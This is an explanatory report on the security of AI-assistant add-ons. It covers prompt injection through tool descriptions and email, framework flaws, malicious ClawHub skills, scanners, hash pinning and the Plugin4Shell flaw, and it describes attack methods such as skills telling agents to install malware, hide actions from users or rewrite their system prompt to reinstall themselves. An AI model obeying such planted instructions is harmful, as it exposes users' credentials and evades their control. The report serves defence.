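Rejecting exact duplicates is easy and worth doing, but it may also block honest add-ons, because many servers could reasonably offer a tool called `search`. Overlapping descriptions are harder to handle. Iqbal and colleagues enabled a plug-in from the beauty retailer Tira alongside one from Jio, a third party that also sold Tira's products. When they asked specifically for Tira, ChatGPT used Jio. If the firm's customer-records add-on and its files add-on are both described as finding customer information, the manager can't assume that a query naming one of them will go to that one.

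### Frameworks that turn model output into code

A misled assistant can normally use only the tools it has, but a flaw in the agent framework can remove that limit. The framework converts the model's text into an operation on a computer. A safe framework passes an argument, such as a city name, as plain data. If the framework instead inserts the argument into a line of code and runs it, any code in the argument becomes part of the program. Someone who can influence the model's output through a web page could then run commands outside the assistant's set of tools.

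According to Cross, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in its Semantic Kernel framework in May 2026. They were in how the framework matched model output to system tools, and they let prompt injection trigger unauthorised code. A more resistant model makes such an attack less likely to start, but the flaws themselves have to be fixed in the framework. Semantic Kernel's result in the tests of misleading descriptions, 23.7%, was ordinary, so that kind of benchmark doesn't measure this risk. A firm that runs its own framework has to install security updates itself, while a ChatGPT or Copilot customer depends on the vendor.

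Some frameworks run model-written code by design. Smolagents presents tools to the model as Python objects and has it write programs that use them. Smolagents had the highest success rate, 34.4%, in the 2026 tests. It can run those programs in a sandbox, which limits the damage they can do to the machine, but the misleading descriptions still reach the model.

### What the platforms do about it

OpenAI compares prompt injection to social engineering, in which outsiders manipulate employees. It says that filters that try to classify incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie. It cites a 2025 attack on ChatGPT in which an email posed as routine follow-up on a company restructuring. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research on that day's emails. OpenAI has responded by training models to resist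 such attacks and limiting the effects of those that succeed.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learns to attack other models, so that OpenAI can find weaknesses and train against them. According to the July announcement, OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. In October, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on indirect prompt injection, where the instruction arrives in outside content, and GPT-6 Luna, the free version's model, scored 95.80%. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the release, the Business plan was among those that got Sol.

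A score of 97.13% is good, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, there would be about an even chance that at least one of 24 attempts worked. Real attempts aren't independent, and ordinary mail contains far fewer attacks than a test set, so this calculation doesn't predict the firm's risk. But it helps explain why Willison calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. The Decoder reports that OpenAI describes firm guarantees against prompt injection as "challenging" and expects the work to take years.

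Willison credits OpenAI's closed platform with one advantage: OpenAI can watch all its users for a new attack and block it quickly. A firm running LangChain on its own server lacks that monitoring, but it can choose the model with the lowest attack success rate and put its own checks around every call. The attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot and the tests of open frameworks show that both closed and open systems have the same weakness.

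The second part of OpenAI's answer is Safe Url, which acts on the tool call and tries to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and has the model look for another way. OpenAI says that in most cases it knows of, the model refuses before Safe Url is needed. It hasn't said how often Safe Url misses a leak when the model doesn't refuse.

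Confirmation helps only if the person notices what is wrong. OpenAI advises users to review the details before they approve an email or a purchase. But Shaikh and Montaruli note that a confirmation prompt like the Agno framework's lets the user check the action without showing where the idea for it came from. The changed recipient that worked so well in MCPTox is hard to notice because the employee asked for an email and expects the prompt. Neither benchmark had a person approving calls, so they don't show how many of these attacks an attentive or a tired employee would stop.

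The newest products let agents act with fewer requests for approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) introduces safeguards for always-on agents that work across a user's connected apps. Users can set rules for what the agent may do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts. If the firm adopts such an agent, the manager should at least require a person's approval for mail to new addresses, changes to customer accounts and expense payments. The agent can draft replies and find free calendar slots without approval.

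## Vetting an add-on before it is installed

Approval prompts limit what an add-on can do once it is running. Vetting aims to keep a bad add-on from being installed at all. Suppose a colleague asks the office manager for a skill that turns PDF invoices into spreadsheets, and public catalogues offer a dozen. The manager can look up each publisher, rely on the store's review, run a scanner, try the skill on a spare computer, or read its files.

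Most of the evidence on these checks comes from skills, because anyone can download a public skill and inspect all of it. The code of a connected app or remote MCP server stays with its operator, so an outsider can vet only the tool descriptions, the answers it returns and the company behind it.

### Malware on ClawHub in early 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its public marketplace for skills. In January 2026, ClawHub let any GitHub account more than a week old publish skills, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. According to a timeline from Secure Blink, attackers uploaded at least 14 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January, and had uploaded more than 230 to ClawHub and GitHub by 1 February.

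The security company Koi (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 335 of them listed a prerequisite for the user to install, which in turn installed Atomic Stealer, malware that steals passwords and other data from Macs. A very popular skill called "Twitter" had a required dependency that downloaded malware of this kind, according to iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal*.

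VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported hundreds of malicious skills for the AI agent OpenClaw in *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026). The security company Socket adds that 314 of them came from a single publisher account. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, the skills often contained no malicious code themselves but told the agent to download and run files from elsewhere.

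OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, and the project brought in VirusTotal to scan them. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi had raised its count of malicious ones to 824, including some fake security scanners. The malicious share had fallen from 12% to about 8%, but the number of malicious skills had more than doubled.

Other reports from those weeks include a count of 1,184 malicious packages, which researchers tied to 12 accounts, and Bitdefender's estimate, according to Unit 42, that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. These figures cover different dates and samples, and they include many near-copies because a few attackers published the same thing many times. *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and found that 607 used a fake prerequisite. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding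 Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) removed duplicates from the same collection, which left 193 skills.

### How common bad add-ons are

A malicious add-on's author means to harm the user, while a vulnerable add-on may have an honest author but contains a weakness that someone else could exploit. Headline writers often confuse the two.

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 left after filtering. A rule-based scanner and a set of language classifiers picked out 12,847 candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged each one, which left 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of those analysed. The team calls these skills vulnerable, but acknowledges that its method can't reliably distinguish between malicious code, careless code and patterns that are merely dangerous. An honest skill that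 installs a library without specifying a version could count as vulnerable. In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the skills the method flagged were vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of all the vulnerable ones.

The same study reports that 5.2% of skills had a high-severity pattern, "strongly suggesting malicious intent". However, severity depended only on the type of pattern, and one high-severity type was collecting API keys from environment variables, which is also where legitimate programs look for them. So the 5.2% are skills to review first, and the figure can't be read as a count of attacks.

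Some of the same researchers then looked specifically for malicious skills. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran each of these in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded whether the skill sent the fake credentials anywhere, contacted undocumented servers or tried to gain extra privileges. The runs raised alerts for 762 skills. Two researchers reviewed these and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection.

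The true number could be higher, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. When the team read 413 of the unconfirmed skills, it judged 1.9% to be missed attacks, and most of the others contained code that the run had never triggered. The number could also be lower. When Yang and colleagues re-read the 157, they agreed that 95 were malicious but classed 34 as benign and 28 as risky or suspicious. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the original team reported them, but this doesn't show that all were malicious, because an open catalogue has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers complain about.

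Two later counts are larger. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, reports that at the end of May ClawHub's own automated checks rated 206 of 67,453 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious. The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills for its report on the first half of 2026. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that, over that period, the number of skills ESET considered suspicious grew from about 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000. Catalogues were also growing quickly, so a user's chance of encountering a malicious skill may not have risen fivefold.

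| Source of the count | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 from two marketplaces, December 2025 | Any weakness or dangerous pattern | 26.1% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 from two marketplaces, January 2026 | Malicious in a test run and on review | 0.16% |
| Koi | All 2,857 on ClawHub, early February 2026 | Malicious on audit | 11.9% |
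| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, May 2026 | "Malicious" in the store's automated verdict | 0.3% |
| ESET, as reported by Palmer | 900,000 in public repositories, first half of 2026 | Blocked as malicious | About 0.3% |

A few skills in a thousand seem to be malicious outside an active campaign, but during one week of a campaign, about one in eight skills in one marketplace were malicious.

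### Publishers and store reviews

The publisher's name is the quickest check and is most useful when the firm already deals with that company. If the expenses vendor runs its own MCP server, installing it adds no new company to the data-flow map. An unfamiliar publisher's name shows very little. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 99.82% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June 2026 named an owner, and the account behind the 314 malicious skills was also a named publisher. Popularity also helps little, since 77.86% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment, and the "Twitter" skill had many users.

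Reputable authors can also publish skills that a firm wouldn't want. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that also accepted commands through the messaging service Telegram without clear access control. The skill worked as intended, but its description didn't properly disclose that it accepted commands through Telegram.

Stores vary widely in how they review add-ons. Of the five skill marketplaces that Yang and colleagues compared, skillsmp.com and skills.rest ran no scanner, while skills.sh showed results from three outside companies. ClawHub runs several scanners, and a language model combines their results with information about the publisher into a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. "Suspicious" means that the user should review the skill before trusting it, and 37.8% of the public skills in the May collection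 had that label. Even human review depends on what the store counts as a problem, as OpenAI's reply to the 2023 plug-in findings showed.

### What scanners catch and miss

A static scanner examines an add-on's files without running them. Rule-based scanners search for patterns, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. Other static scanners use a language model to judge whether a skill's behaviour fits its stated purpose. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills.

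| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Rules | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter | Agent using Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | Agent using GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |

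Adding a language model helped a great deal, but switching models could increase false alarms fivefold. The table also overstates performance on real attacks, because researchers constructed 643 of the 886 malicious skills. On the collection that included the 95 confirmed skills, Tencent's scanner scored 0.79 with one model and 0.16 with another, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms.

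Results for the same product also vary between studies. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner, used with a language model, caught 85% of malicious skills but flagged 40 of 60 benign ones. That study counted every "unsafe" verdict, whereas Yang and colleagues counted only findings of high or critical severity.

In about three-quarters of their misses, going by the causes that Yang and colleagues list, the scanners that use a language model had detected the problem but rated it too low or dismissed it on review. A firm that sees only the final verdict could not tell these misses from attacks the scanner never detected.

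Traditional malware scanning is good at recognising known malware inside a package but poor at judging a sentence in plain English. *AgentTrap* (2026) uploaded 91 malicious skills to VirusTotal, which flagged none of them. A language model that read the files flagged 80, along with 2 of 50 benign skills. On ClawHub, by contrast, VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict.

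Scanners often disagree because they look for different things. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Two annotators also judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output. After weighting, each scanner caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the annotators thought a person should review. Of the skills that no scanner flagged, the annotators would have sent 24% for review. The annotators weren't judging malice alone, and the estimates apply to a pool of only 276 skills, but a clean badge on ClawHub doesn't mean that a skill needs no further review.

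### False alarms

In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (September 2026), Churchill describes running SkillSpector's rules on the skills his company already used. He reports that the scanner flagged 39 of the 53 (his breakdown adds up to 38) and recommended against installing 15. Nearly all of the 15 were official plug-ins from the vendors of the tools his company used. One got a high-severity warning for prompt injection because the scanner matched the phrase "ignore previous instructions", which the skill included as an example of text the agent should ignore.

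Yang and colleagues found that the scanner SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills they checked. In their own tests, access to passwords, keys or local settings accounted for 36% of the findings behind false alarms. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its API key to the service that had issued it, which is how the skill logs in. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library for researchers, documents the same kind of false alarm. Of its 11 skills with a critical finding, 8 openly name a key they need.

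More context can clear up many of these cases. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill, comparing each skill with the rest of its GitHub project. Only 15 still looked suspicious. The comparison cost about a cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to run it regularly. But an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill, and the manual check covered only 18 projects.

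### A worked example

Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidate skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 80% of them but wrongly rejects 28% of the good ones. The 5% is close to the high-severity share in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. The 80% is a round figure between the results for rules alone and the best results with a language model. The 28% is Churchill's 15 out of 53, assuming all 15 were harmless.

1. Of the 50 malicious skills, the scanner rejects 40 and passes 10.
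2. Of the 950 good skills, it rejects 266 and passes 684.
3. It therefore rejects 306 skills, of which 40 (13%) are malicious.
4. It passes 694 skills, of which 10 (1.4%) are malicious.

If the firm's staff install 20 skills picked at random from the 694, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 25%. Without the scanner, it would be about 64%. The scanner is well worth running, but a 25% chance of installing malware is still far too high for a firm that holds customer records.

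If only 0.5% of the candidates are malicious, which is nearer to the 2026 counts, and everything else stays the same, the scanner rejects 283 skills, of which 4 are malicious, and passes 717, of which 1 is malicious. The chance that 20 random picks from the passed skills include the malicious one drops to about 3%. But the scanner now raises about 70 false alarms for every malicious skill it catches, and whoever handles the alarms will probably stop reading them. Churchill advises running the scanner on every new skill and reading what it found, but never letting it block installations automatically.

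Staff search for common tasks rather than picking skills at random, and attackers name their skills to match those searches, so the real risk could be higher than the calculated one.

### Test runs and reading the files

The manager needs only one invoice skill, not 694, so there is time for slower checks. One is a test run, in which somebody installs the skill on a spare computer that holds made-up invoices and a fake password but no real accounts, and records what the skill opens and where it connects. The manager may need the firm's IT supplier to set this up. A bad result is strong evidence against the skill, but a good result shows only how it behaved that day. If its script does harm only after a certain date, or only when an invoice is above a certain amount, the test will probably miss it.

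People skip reading more readily than any other check, but it can be quite effective for skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* found that 84.2% of the 632 weaknesses in the malicious skills were written in ordinary language in `SKILL.md`. The manager should open this file as plain text, because formatted pages can hide comments. An instruction to install something first, an unfamiliar web address or a request to keep something from the user is reason enough to choose another skill. Some authors make no effort to hide their attacks, but *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 skills that hid an attack inside legitimate-looking functions.

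The scripts need reading too. One skill, `math-calculator`, had harmless-looking instructions but included a Python file that gave an outsider control of the user's machine. If nobody at the firm can read Python, a skill without scripts is a safer choice, though its text can still include commands for the agent to run.

The manager shouldn't rely on the permissions a skill declares. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,309 listings from two marketplaces in the summer of 2026. Half showed evidence that they could run commands on the user's machine, and 13% that they could access passwords or keys. Of the 6,061 with a readable header, only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those declared less than their files could do. The declaration also doesn't restrict the skill. In at least one major agent, it only removes the confirmation prompts for the tools it lists.

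Reading an add-on takes time and doesn't always give a clear answer. The two researchers who labelled the 200 skills for *Agent Skills in the Wild* spent 15 to 30 minutes on each and initially disagreed on 34. At that speed, reading Churchill's 53 skills would take between 13 and 27 hours. A reader also can't tell what a download link will deliver next month or what the author will put in the next update.

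### Closed and open stores

The argument for a closed store is largely about that reading time. One competent review can serve every customer, and the store can withdraw a bad add-on for all of them with one decision. The skills on ClawHub in June 2026 included 26,229 created in March alone. At 15 to 30 minutes each, reading them would have taken roughly 40 to 80 people working full-time for a month. At the same speed, one person could have reviewed the 888 apps in ChatGPT's directory in May 2026 in 6 to 11 weeks. Human review is practical for a closed store partly because it lists far fewer add-ons.

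There is little evidence on how well that review works. The large skill studies sampled open catalogues, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* excluded official, curated collections. It cites a survey of 755,297 custom GPTs that found 2,051 with policy violations, or 0.27%, but those violations included harmful content and privacy leaks, so the figure can't be compared with the 0.16% for malicious skills. A reviewed directory would probably have stopped someone from uploading 314 near-identical skills from one account, but it is much less clear whether it would stop a single well-made malicious skill.

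Open catalogues can remove skills quickly too, as they did with the 157 that were reported. The effect of removal depends on how the store distributes its skills. ClawHub hosts the files itself, but Skills.sh only points to GitHub, according to Holzbauer and colleagues, so the files can stay online after the listing is gone. Removal from either store may not delete copies that users have already installed. By contrast, Microsoft scans every extension in its marketplace for the VS Code editor, and when it blocks one, the editor uninstalls it from users' machines, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026).

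Not every customer of a platform gets the same protection. Novaknown, citing Anthropic's help pages, reports that Anthropic opened a marketplace of Claude add-ons to its Team plan in February 2026 and began scanning add-ons for malicious code in August, but only for Enterprise plans. Enterprise requires at least 20 seats and charges extra for usage. Anthropic says the scan "isn't a guarantee", and under its directory terms it has no obligation to monitor what developers list.

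If the firm used Claude, its 40 people would be enough for an Enterprise plan, and the scan might be worth the extra cost. On the Team plan, the owner can stop staff from creating skills and have one person read each skill before sharing it with everyone. If staff can still create skills, that person will have to ask them for the files, because Team administrators can see the names of those skills but not their contents.

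## Making sure the reviewed version is the one that runs

Suppose the office manager finds a good invoice skill, has someone read every file in it and approves it on a Monday. The approval covers the files as they were that day, but staff would go on using the skill under the same name after it changed. By Friday the author may have published an update or handed the project to somebody else. The skill may also tell the agent to follow instructions on a web page whose owner can rewrite it at any time, or depend on a server whose code the manager has never seen.

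### How add-ons changed after review in 2026

In June 2026 the security company AIR tested how far a harmless-looking skill could spread. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, the skill offered to build a landing page with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR submitted it to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars on GitHub, which accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. The skill instructed the agent to install software by following the documentation at a web address AIR controlled. At first the address led to the real Stitch documentation, and every scanner AIR tried passed the skill. Once enough people had installed it, AIR changed the page to instruct the agent to download and run a script.

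AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but AIR is the only source for that figure and sells a managed marketplace for add-ons. It later wrote that it had "seized control" of these agents, although the script only collected the user's email address. The method is better supported than the numbers. Hoppe (2026) traced the submission, its review and the skill file on GitHub in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that skills that fetch content from web addresses are risky because the content can change after vetting.

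A link can also become harmful without the skill's author intending it. Many authors put a made-up web address in their instructions as an example, and somebody else may own that address or buy it later. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that the security company Manifold Security found such addresses redirecting to scams. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that only some visitors saw the scam, so a reviewer who opened the link could have found nothing wrong. The 349 skills each mention one of the addresses, but an agent may never visit an address that appears only as an example.

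Attackers have already used updates to turn clean skills malicious. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign in which attackers published skills on the registry skills.sh under names very close to those of genuine ones. One family, which imitated skills for an AI tool called Paperclip, gathered installs while it was clean, and the attackers then added malicious code on 11 July 2026. By 2 August the family had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity, which sells security for agents and published its findings that month, stresses that these are not unique users. The total also includes installs from before 11 July, so nobody can tell from it how many people ran the malicious version. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the skills contained instructions for agents to collect login keys, cloud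 credentials and database passwords and send them to the attackers.

An attacker may be able to take over an existing skill instead of publishing a new one. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that the company could hijack 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, by taking over the repositories they came from. These figures are also AIR's own. A repository can change hands because its owner sells it, loses the password or gives up the account name. A customer who checks the publisher's name would see no difference.

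### Hashes, signatures and pins

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of the word `hello` begins with `2cf24dba`, and the hash of `Hello` begins with `185f8db3`. The method is designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. Two people can therefore compare hashes to check whether they have the same file, without sending the file itself.

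A signature links a package's hash to a publisher. The publisher keeps a private key and gives out a matching public key. To sign a package, the publisher's software combines the package's hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key signed exactly those files. It doesn't show that the files are safe or that they are the ones a reviewer read, because a publisher can also sign a harmful update.

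Attackers can also misuse legitimate signed software. *TrojanPony Campaign Uses Notepad++ Updater to Spread MopsStealer* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that AIR found code from one campaign in 487 public GitHub repositories, some of it disguised as AI coding skills. The attackers used a signed updater for the text editor Notepad++ to install data-stealing malware. Checking only the updater's signature would not have detected the attack.

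Pinning fixes an installation to one reviewed version, identified by its hash. It takes five steps.

1. A reviewer reads the add-on's files and computes their hash.
2. The store, or the firm itself, records the hash next to the add-on's name.
3. When somebody installs the add-on, the host downloads the files, often from the author's own repository.
4. The host computes the hash of what it received and compares it with the recorded one.
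5. If the two differ, the host refuses to load the add-on.

For add-ons kept in Git, the system most programmers use to track code changes, the recorded value is usually a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the whole project.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | The author has used the same label | The author can put different files behind the label |
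| Signature | The holder of the publisher's key signed these files | A thief may have the key, or the publisher may sign something harmful |
| Pin | The files are identical to the reviewed ones | The reviewer may have missed something, or the files may fetch new instructions |

A pin from June would have protected a Paperclip user from the July change, but someone who first pinned the skill on 12 July would have locked in the malicious version. A pin would also stop a new owner of a hijacked repository from substituting different files. It would not have protected users from AIR's test skill, whose own files never changed.

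The reviewer should pin any text that a skill links to. If the invoice skill sends the agent to a setup page, the reviewer can copy the page into the skill's folder, delete the link and then compute the hash. The reviewer should also pin software libraries, because a script that installs the latest version of a library each time it runs can behave differently from one day to the next.

Pinning is often optional. Red Hat (2026) warns about Claude Code plug-in updates that have neither a pinned version nor a content hash. Anyone who reinstalls such a plug-in gets whatever is then in the main branch of its repository, so a malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plug-in while it remains there. Red Hat adds that a skill may invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. Pinning the skill's folder covers the command and script if they are in it, but can't cover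 the server.

### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026 AIR published a flaw it calls Plugin4Shell. Four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) left out step 4, so they did not verify that the code they received for a pinned plug-in was the pinned code. Even if a store had reviewed a plug-in carefully and recorded the right hash, the agent could have installed different code and reported success.

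AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September.

| Host | Response | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on 17 June | 2.1.179 |
| Codex | AIR verified OpenAI's fix on 12 August | 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | None |
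| Gemini CLI | Google said on 4 August that it would not patch a product it was retiring | None planned |

According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, the fix is one added line that makes the agent check whether the plug-in it received matches the pin and stop if it doesn't. Sakis (2026), in a German report also titled *Plugin4Shell*, notes that GitHub's only reported reply was that its own hosting service blocks the attack. But Copilot also accepts plug-ins hosted elsewhere, so a firm that uses Copilot should stick to plug-ins hosted on GitHub until Microsoft changes the agent itself.

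Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors. OpenAI's list of changes had a line about verifying plug-ins. Anthropic's notes for the fixed version covered scrolling, dropped connections and loading speed, so a customer who reads release notes to decide which updates matter would have skipped it. Sakis, citing The Register, reported no known attack as of 21 September, so AIR's "millions of agents" refers to installations that had the flaw, not known victims.

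According to Sakis, Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins automatically by default, so the wrong code could have arrived without any action by the user. But automatic updates of the host itself helped customers. Anthropic released its fix on 16 June, three months before the flaw became public, and customers whose copies of Claude Code updated automatically had it well before then. It therefore makes sense for the firm to let the host update automatically and to keep add-ons at the approved version.

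In this case the store worked correctly and the host broke the guarantee. AIR argues that no marketplace can fully guarantee that the reviewed version runs, because the agent determines which code the pin refers to. AIR also has a product to sell here, but its argument is sound. A store can only record which version it reviewed. Only the last program to handle the files before they run can establish whether they match that version, so that program should compare them, even if the store and the download service have already done so.

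This matters more as stores, formats and hosts come from different organisations. Agent Plugins 1.0 leaves installation to each host, so one host may check a package against its pin while another may install the same package, with the same pin, without checking. Having one company run both the plug-in directory and the host doesn't prevent the mistake either, since Anthropic and OpenAI each run both and both made it.

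### Add-ons on somebody else's server

The firm can pin its charts skill and the new invoice skill because it can hold their files. The other six add-ons rely on servers that their operators can change at any time, so the firm can't pin them.

A host that the firm runs can save the name, description and schema of every tool a server shows to the model, compute a hash of the list, and compare it each time the server connects. This would catch a new tool, an added argument or a hidden instruction in a description. It would miss a change to the server's code that leaves the list the same. For example, the expenses vendor could start copying receipts to an advertising company without changing its tool list. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware identifying the code it is running, could help detect such changes where an operator offers it.

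Hosted add-ons are easier to fix and remove. The operator can repair a bug for every customer in an afternoon, while a pinned skill keeps its bugs until somebody approves a new version. Once the firm disconnects a hosted add-on, there is usually no copy left on the firm's laptops. These benefits may justify letting an add-on change after review if the firm already trusts the vendor with its expenses or customer records, because a dishonest vendor could misuse those records with or without an AI assistant. They don't justify taking the same risk with an unknown developer.

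### A procedure for the firm

The Next Web recommends routing new skills through a single source that the firm controls. In a 40-person firm, this can be a shared folder of approved skills that only the manager and the IT supplier can change. Staff install skills from that folder and never directly from a public catalogue.

At approval, the manager records enough to recognise a later change.

| What to record | Invoice skill | Expenses server |
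|---|---|---|
| Origin | Publisher, repository address and commit hash | Vendor and server address |
| What the reviewer saw | A copy of the whole folder and its hash | A copy of every tool's name, description and schema |
| Outside dependencies | Every library and web address it uses | The vendor's own suppliers, from the data-flow map |
| Permissions | Which folders it may read | Which actions need a person's approval |
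| Decision | Who approved it and when | Who approved it and when |

Keeping a copy of the reviewed skill folder matters as much as recording its hash, because a hash shows that something has changed but not what. With the copy, a reviewer can use a program to compare the two versions and read only the changed lines instead of the whole skill.

Each time the host starts, a short script from the IT supplier should compute the hash of every installed skill before it loads, compare the hashes with the approved list, and block any skill that doesn't match. The list has to be stored where staff accounts can't change it, or a malicious skill could add itself. For hosted add-ons in a product such as ChatGPT, the manager can't insert a script and will have to compare the tool lists by eye, perhaps once a month, as far as the product shows them.

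A mismatch, a new tool, a changed description, a request for wider permissions or a change of owner should trigger a new review. Hosted add-ons also need reviews on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, because a change on the server may not be visible from outside. Waiting a week or two before accepting an update takes little effort but is not enough on its own. The Paperclip skills had been malicious for 22 days by the date of Zenity's install count, so a firm with a two-week delay would still have accepted the malicious version.

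Revoking an add-on takes more than removing it from a list. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub took down the skills that Zenity reported within 12 hours, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, but anyone who had installed one had to remove it by hand. One skill told the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill after deletion. The firm should work in this order:

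1. Switch the add-on off for everyone and remove it from the shared folder.
2. Cancel its access at the other end, in the settings of the mail provider or whichever service it was connected to.
3. Delete it from each computer, then check the assistant's standing instructions and its other skills for anything the add-on may have changed.
4. Look through the tool-call log, if the firm has one, for what the add-on read and sent.

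If the firm is only retiring an add-on it no longer needs, that is enough. If a malicious version has run, Zenity Labs advises treating both the agent and the machine as compromised. The IT supplier should then wipe the laptop and, from a different computer, replace every password and key that was on it.

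## The proposal to separate application, protocol and hardware

Several of the checks described so far depend on what the platform allows. If the firm uses ChatGPT, the office manager can't put a filter between the model and a tool, or choose the machine that runs the host. To reduce this dependence, Hou, Zhao and Wang's *The Next Frontier of LLM Applications* (March 2025) proposes separating the application, protocol and hardware layers, so that a customer could replace one without rebuilding the other two.

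### The diagnosis

An LLM app store makes an application easy to build, but the application works only in that store. A developer who has configured a chatbot in the GPT Store must rebuild it for rival platforms such as Poe and Coze. Agent frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGen don't require a store, but they lack common interfaces, so developers can't easily combine parts made for different frameworks. Devices built around a language model, such as Humane's wearable AI Pin and Plaud's voice recorders, depend on their makers' software.

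*AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang et al., 2025) describes similar problems with agent frameworks. Most relied on their platform for storage, logging and routing, and they often found and identified other agents through methods that were specific to the platform or set up by hand. Graphical tools such as Dify made agents easier to control and debug, but their proprietary development kits described capabilities inconsistently, which made it harder to connect platforms.

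Part of the diagnosis is now out of date. In March 2025, MCP was four months old and nobody had published an open format for skills or plug-ins. The complaint about stores still applies to custom GPTs, because OpenAI is retiring the format and firms can't simply run their GPTs elsewhere.

### What each layer does

The application layer holds what distinguishes one assistant from another: its configuration, knowledge files, plug-ins and means of distribution. For the firm, that would include the written rule on which expense claims need a second approval, the current price list, the eight add-ons (with the new invoice skill in place of the translator) and the shared folder of approved skills. The application would specify each task without naming the machine that should carry it out.

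The protocol layer connects the application to whatever runs its tasks. It first establishes who is making a request through decentralised identity, in which the holder of an identifier proves ownership with a cryptographic key instead of a platform account. It then authorises each request separately, so approval to read one file doesn't carry over to the next. It also selects where a task should run, much as data centres spread jobs over many computers, and sends the data there. For transport, the paper cites protocols ranging from QUIC, which provides fast, encrypted web connections, to MQTT, which suits small devices with weak connections.

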